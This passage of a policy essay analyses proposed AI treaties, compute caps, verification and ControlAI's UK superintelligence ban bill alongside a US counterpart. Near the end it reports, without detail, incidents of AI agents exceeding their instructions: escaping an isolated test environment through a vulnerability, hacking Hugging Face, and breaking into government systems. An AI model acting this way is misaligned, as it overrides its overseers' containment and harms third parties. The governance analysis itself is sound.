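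Inspectors must also find out whether registered chips are training a new model or running an old one. For now, they would need regular access to the machines. Chips that could securely report their own use would make this easier, and Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about such chips. The most optimistic expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think the chips will never work between rival states. States may also refuse inspections that could expose military or commercial secrets. As one remedy, the board suggests that rivals build and guard neutral data centers together.

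The board is more confident about simpler checks. It thinks outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, where it is and how much of it goes to training. Nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model. A compute cap therefore has an advantage over the treaty's separate ban on AGI, which inspectors could not enforce by counting chips.

Detecting a possible violation helps only if someone is willing to act on it. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, initially just the US and China, could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so the US and China could each block an inspection of its own facilities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. A similar rule would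 strengthen MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections.

Scher and colleagues also include the penalties that Miotti and Wasil left out, and argue that stating them openly would deter cheating. States could respond to a violation with trade restrictions and visa bans, and as a last resort with sabotage or military strikes on data centers. These threats might deter a weak state, but attacking a nuclear-armed one would risk a war, and some governments would hesitate to sign an agreement that allowed other members to strike their data centers.

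### Joining and leaving

Miotti and Wasil's treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. The low requirement would let the US and China start by themselves. But two countries with no AI industry could also bring the treaty into force, and it would then restrict almost nothing.

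If the United States or China joined without the other, its companies would have to stop while their competitors continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Requiring both to ratify before the treaty took effect would protect whichever joined first, but either could then block the treaty by refusing.

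A state could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT allow withdrawal on the same grounds, with 90 days' and three months' notice respectively, although Finke gives six months for the NPT. Only North Korea has used the NPT's clause. The longer notice is a modest improvement, but a departing state would keep its chips and could spend the six months preparing a large training run.

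Scher and colleagues would require a state to give a year's notice before withdrawing, and during that year it must give up its large chip clusters or have them destroyed. A government that has decided to leave seems unlikely to cooperate. Finke prefers four months, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data center in that time and the members would need to be free to respond. The right notice period therefore depends on whether members who leave or countries that never joined pose the greater danger.

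To persuade states to join, *Taking control* suggests export controls on advanced chips for those that stay out, technical expertise from MAGIC for those that join, and diplomatic pressure, including sanctions. The treaty itself includes none of these measures. Export controls would put the most pressure on countries that import their chips. They would put little pressure on the US, whose companies design most of the best chips, and their effect on China would weaken as its own chip industry improves.

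### The difficulty of enforcing a treaty in China

In 2025 a critic of *A Narrow Path*, a later ControlAI plan, asked how such a treaty would work in China's political system. The plan relies on independent national regulators, but Chinese regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, and officials or favoured companies can put pressure on them. The critic suggests aiming for competent regulators and outside checks instead. China already does this in civil nuclear power, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside Chinese agencies.

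Another problem is that local officials advance their careers through economic growth, so they may protect an AI company that brings investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until Beijing sent its own inspectors. For AI, the critic recommends central government inspections. The critic also recommends international training and equipment for local officials, which would also let outsiders see what those officials were doing.

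The critic worries most that China might abandon the treaty once it could make its own advanced chips, because it would then have less to lose from being cut off. The suggested remedy is to offer lasting benefits from the start, such as a share in the profits from safe AI and a prominent role in joint research. The same reasoning applies to the US, which already depends much less on others for chips. The critic thinks the US and its leading AI companies may currently be the larger obstacle.

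These objections are more serious for the 2023 treaty than for MIRI's draft, which would send foreign inspectors to the data centers. Miotti and Wasil rely on each government to report its own hardware, at least until states agree on an inspection protocol. If local officials misled Beijing, China could submit a false report without intending to.

### A conditional treaty as an alternative

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposed in 2025, would require less of states at first. AI safety institutes in the member countries would set a compute threshold and audit any model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to stop development. The treaty would not exempt any international laboratory, and it would be effective only if both the US and China joined.

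Governments could accept this alternative more easily than a ban, since they would give up nothing until an institute found a danger. But it relies on audits, and the proposal acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. That was one of Miotti and Wasil's reasons for wanting a cap. An institute may also be able to do its most thorough tests only on models developed in its own country, so the US and China would have to trust each other's results. China had no official institute when the proposal appeared, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

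### Where governments stood in late 2026

By late 2026 governments were discussing international rules for AI more seriously, but the largest powers had not agreed to a limit on training. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The US and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

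Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight is close to the aim of Article VI of the treaty, but Guterres cannot require any state to accept it.

President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Earlier that month he had accepted the idea of guardrails, provided they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). A treaty that bound both countries equally might meet that condition, but only if American officials could verify that China was complying.

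## How ControlAI moved from a compute cap to a ban on superintelligence

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty relied mainly on its compute cap, because its separate ban on AGI and superintelligence included no test for recognising them. ControlAI now asks governments to ban superintelligence and the research most likely to lead to it, using compute mainly to identify which companies to watch.

### A Narrow Path

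In 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan. In the first phase, Safety, countries pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, they set up an international system that can survive rivalry between states and stop rogue developers. In the third, Flourishing, scientists learn how to measure intelligence and build powerful AI that stays under human control. The 20-year period was new, since the 2023 treaty had let its agency end the moratorium whenever it found the evidence compelling.

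No FLOP limit could last that long by itself. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall about 3.5 billion-fold in 20 years, and the 2023 cap would have to shrink to what one H100 can do in under a second. The trend may not continue for 20 years, but even after ten, the cap would have to shrink to what one H100 can do in half a day.

*A Narrow Path* still uses compute to decide who needs a licence, but it would also ban AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the environment they run in, and "unbounded" AIs. An AI is unbounded if nobody can give a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous capabilities. This last ban continues the demand in *Taking control* for evidence of safety before development. An international laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would take over much of MAGIC's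 role.

The ban on AIs that improve other AIs met the most resistance. One critic thought it would prevent few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The plan's authors replied that it applied only to "found systems", which a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, and not to code that people write, so they believed it left most software untouched. The critic pointed out that the definition still seemed to cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. This is correct, because training is a form of mathematical optimisation. Under the ban, a company could not use one language model to help develop the next.

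Another critic objected that regulators cannot easily stop algorithmic progress by monitoring large data centers. The ban on AI-improving AI would slow one source of that progress, but human researchers could still find better training methods with small experiments. The plan therefore only partly fixes this weakness in the 2023 treaty.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's next project, the Direct Institutional Plan of 2025, was to brief legislators individually and give them specific policies to adopt. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, one of the plan's briefs, proposed turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. Data centers and cloud companies would need a compute licence if their capacity exceeded 10^17 operations per second. Anyone building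 a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product did not make the model significantly more capable.

The training threshold is ten times the 2023 cap, and developers who want to exceed it need a licence instead of facing a ban. To get one, they must present risk-reduction plans that match the promises companies made at the Seoul summit, including procedures for shutting a system down. This would turn company policies into law, roughly as Paul Christiano suggested in 2023, but regulators would still depend on tests and safeguards that Miotti and Wasil considered unreliable or missing.

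The compute licence would apply to far smaller facilities than the training licence might suggest. About 100 H100s can perform 10^17 operations per second at full speed, but at a realistic speed they would take nearly eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would therefore know about data centers long before they could train a frontier model alone, and could notice a developer splitting a training run among several of them. Operators would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities, which are much more precise requirements than the reporting duty in the 2023 treaty.

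Four prohibitions would apply even below the thresholds. Three come from *A Narrow Path*, and the fourth bans AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and have offenders prosecuted. If the regulator judged an AI's access to outside networks unsafe, it could forbid that access even if the AI's operator allowed it. Many ordinary AI agents need the internet to do their work, so the effect on them would depend on how the regulator used this power.

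### Support in the British Parliament

Since November 2024, ControlAI has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and by its own count more than 100 lawmakers support its campaign. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the group started with no contacts in Parliament and had about three people working directly on British parliamentary advocacy. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk since the campaign began. In March 2026 a group of MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would revive the kill switch of 2023 under government control, letting the government shut down data centers in an AI emergency.

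Supporting the campaign does not necessarily mean supporting a ban. In The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel described a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who see superintelligence as a security threat and want "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", a position many people could accept without wanting to prohibit anything. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter of 11 September 2026 to ask Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban. That is about one in twenty members of the two houses. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and came from both the governing party and the opposition.

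ControlAI also campaigns in other countries. Its *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, but names Canada as the country that should negotiate it, presumably because someone reused a Canadian version.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced the ban, called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that ControlAI wrote it. Sobel used a procedure that lets an MP outside the government propose a new law in a short speech, and bills introduced this way very rarely pass.

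ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains no FLOP figure. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the UK's security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The 2023 treaty compared AI with human performance at intellectual tasks, while the bill's definition is based on the harm a system could do to a state, which fits Sobel's argument that superintelligence is a threat to national security.

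Fully testing whether a system met this definition would be far too dangerous. The draft therefore also restricts "precursors", meaning things that make superintelligence more likely, including computing power. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers of AI computing power, who would have to record their customers, how much each one uses and, if they know it, the purpose. No training run would need a licence, whatever its size.

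The draft also lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if an AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid "material" improvements in these skills. An improvement is material if a qualified expert would consider it meaningful.

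Automated AI research would be a crime in itself. The ban would apply when an AI shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. Engineers could still have an AI write code for a design they had approved, so this rule is narrower than the one in *A Narrow Path* and partly addresses the complaint that the earlier ban was too broad.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the court would normally order its models destroyed. A company accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not use a voluntary safety policy as a defence.

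Several other parts of the draft continue or improve on the 2023 treaty:

- Ministers would have to rehearse their response to a dangerous AI every six months, much like the earlier kill-switch drills.
- Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without the company watching.
- Whistleblowers would have an anonymous channel to the authorities, and retaliation against them would be a crime.
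- The government would have to seek a worldwide ban and host or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject twice a year.

The draft has no equivalent of MAGIC, and its prohibitions also bind the Crown, so a state laboratory would have no exemption.

The precursor rules could affect much more than superintelligence. Work designed to materially improve one of the four skills counts as facilitating superintelligence. A security company that trained an AI to break into networks to find their weak points could therefore face the maximum penalty. If a model became better at hacking as a side effect of general training, the court would presume a substantial risk, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer had failed to consider that risk or had acted unreasonably.

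Such side effects are common. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), cites tests by the government's AI Security Institute in which the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Almost any new frontier model would probably trigger the presumption. The bill might therefore discourage frontier training in Britain as much as a compute cap would, while leaving developers less sure of what was legal.

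The draft law would also cover some projects that a limit on British data centers would miss, because it applies if a substantial part of the technical or organizational work takes place in the UK. A London laboratory that designed a model and trained it on chips in the United States might break the law.

### The government's refusal

The government immediately rejected the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Narayan had told Parliament that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions in several incidents that summer. In one, an agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape from an isolated test environment. Narayan thought existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and listed spending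 and cybersecurity measures in response to them.

Sobel drew the opposite conclusion from an incident in which OpenAI's systems escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, seeing it as an early warning that developers could not control what they were building. Narayan explains the incidents themselves better, since testers had deliberately reduced some safeguards and misconfigured some environments. But good security against today's agents does not show that anyone could contain a superintelligence. Narayan acknowledged that AI could become a significant danger if it advanced faster than the means of controlling it.

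In early October Narayan wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Narayan also argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks the copyright claim overstates the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies anything else, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime.

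Copyright law is a poor substitute for the bill. It concerns where training data comes from, so it would allow a dangerous model trained on licensed data, and British copyright law does little about models trained abroad. The shortage of data centers is a more serious point, because it means a British ban would prevent little unless other countries adopted one too. Sobel had admitted that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but hoped it would at least force the government to confront the threat.

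The Commons did not debate Sobel's bill on 13 November, the date set for its second reading. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 other bills for that day. The bill was also missing from UK Parliament's list for 4 December. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to open a debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake planned to use the debate, which would not itself change the law, to call for binding rules and limits on "runaway machine intelligence".

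The AI Security Institute had written to warn that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, Burnham took a stronger position and proposed four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027: people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should be used for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. The Prime Minister's Office named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

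The letter from the 70 parliamentarians had also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement, so the government accepted part of the request. But the letter had asked for support for the bill too, and the four principles contain no prohibition and no limit on compute or capability. Read strictly, the principle of human control would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control. A developer could still start building one and promise to keep it under control, whereas Sobel's bill would make the attempt a crime.

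### The American bill

On 23 September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

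Miotti made a similar demand on the same day in the *Time* essay *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Out-Law reported that ControlAI was also working with legislators outside Britain on similar bans. It mentions the American bill in the same passage but does not credit ControlAI with any part in it, and the shared date and aim are not enough to show that ControlAI was involved.

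In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Two years earlier, the critic of *A Narrow Path* had thought such a ban too unpopular to pass. No such ban has passed, but by that November both Burnham and Casar were treating self-improving AI as an urgent problem.

### A number or a definition

Unlike a FLOP limit, a ban on superintelligence does not go out of date when algorithms improve, and it leaves people free to use large amounts of compute for harmless purposes. But nobody can calculate in advance whether a model will be a superintelligence, the way a developer can calculate its training compute. This uncertainty matters because the penalty could be life imprisonment.

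The American bill shows how hard it is to define superintelligence. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already outperforms people at many intellectual tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks are enough for the bill to cover a system. The American magazine *Reason* raised a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

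ControlAI's definition is harder to apply that broadly, because no current chatbot can defeat the British army, but its limits are still not entirely clear. AI agents have broken into government systems in Australia and the US, and a prosecutor might argue that a system able to do this on a larger scale could "circumvent" the authorities and cause serious damage. The four precursor skills pose a greater risk to existing companies, because frontier models already have them to some degree and get better at them with each generation.

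The Direct Institutional Plan combined the two approaches better than either the 2023 treaty or the 2026 bill. It used compute only to decide which developers a regulator would examine, and based its prohibitions on what a system could do. Under the bill, the Home Secretary could still reintroduce numerical thresholds as evidence of a material improvement in a dangerous skill.

An international agreement would need a numerical limit on compute even more, because inspectors can check compute more easily than capabilities. If Britain ever negotiated the worldwide ban that the bill calls for, the US and China would probably want a limit they could check by counting chips.
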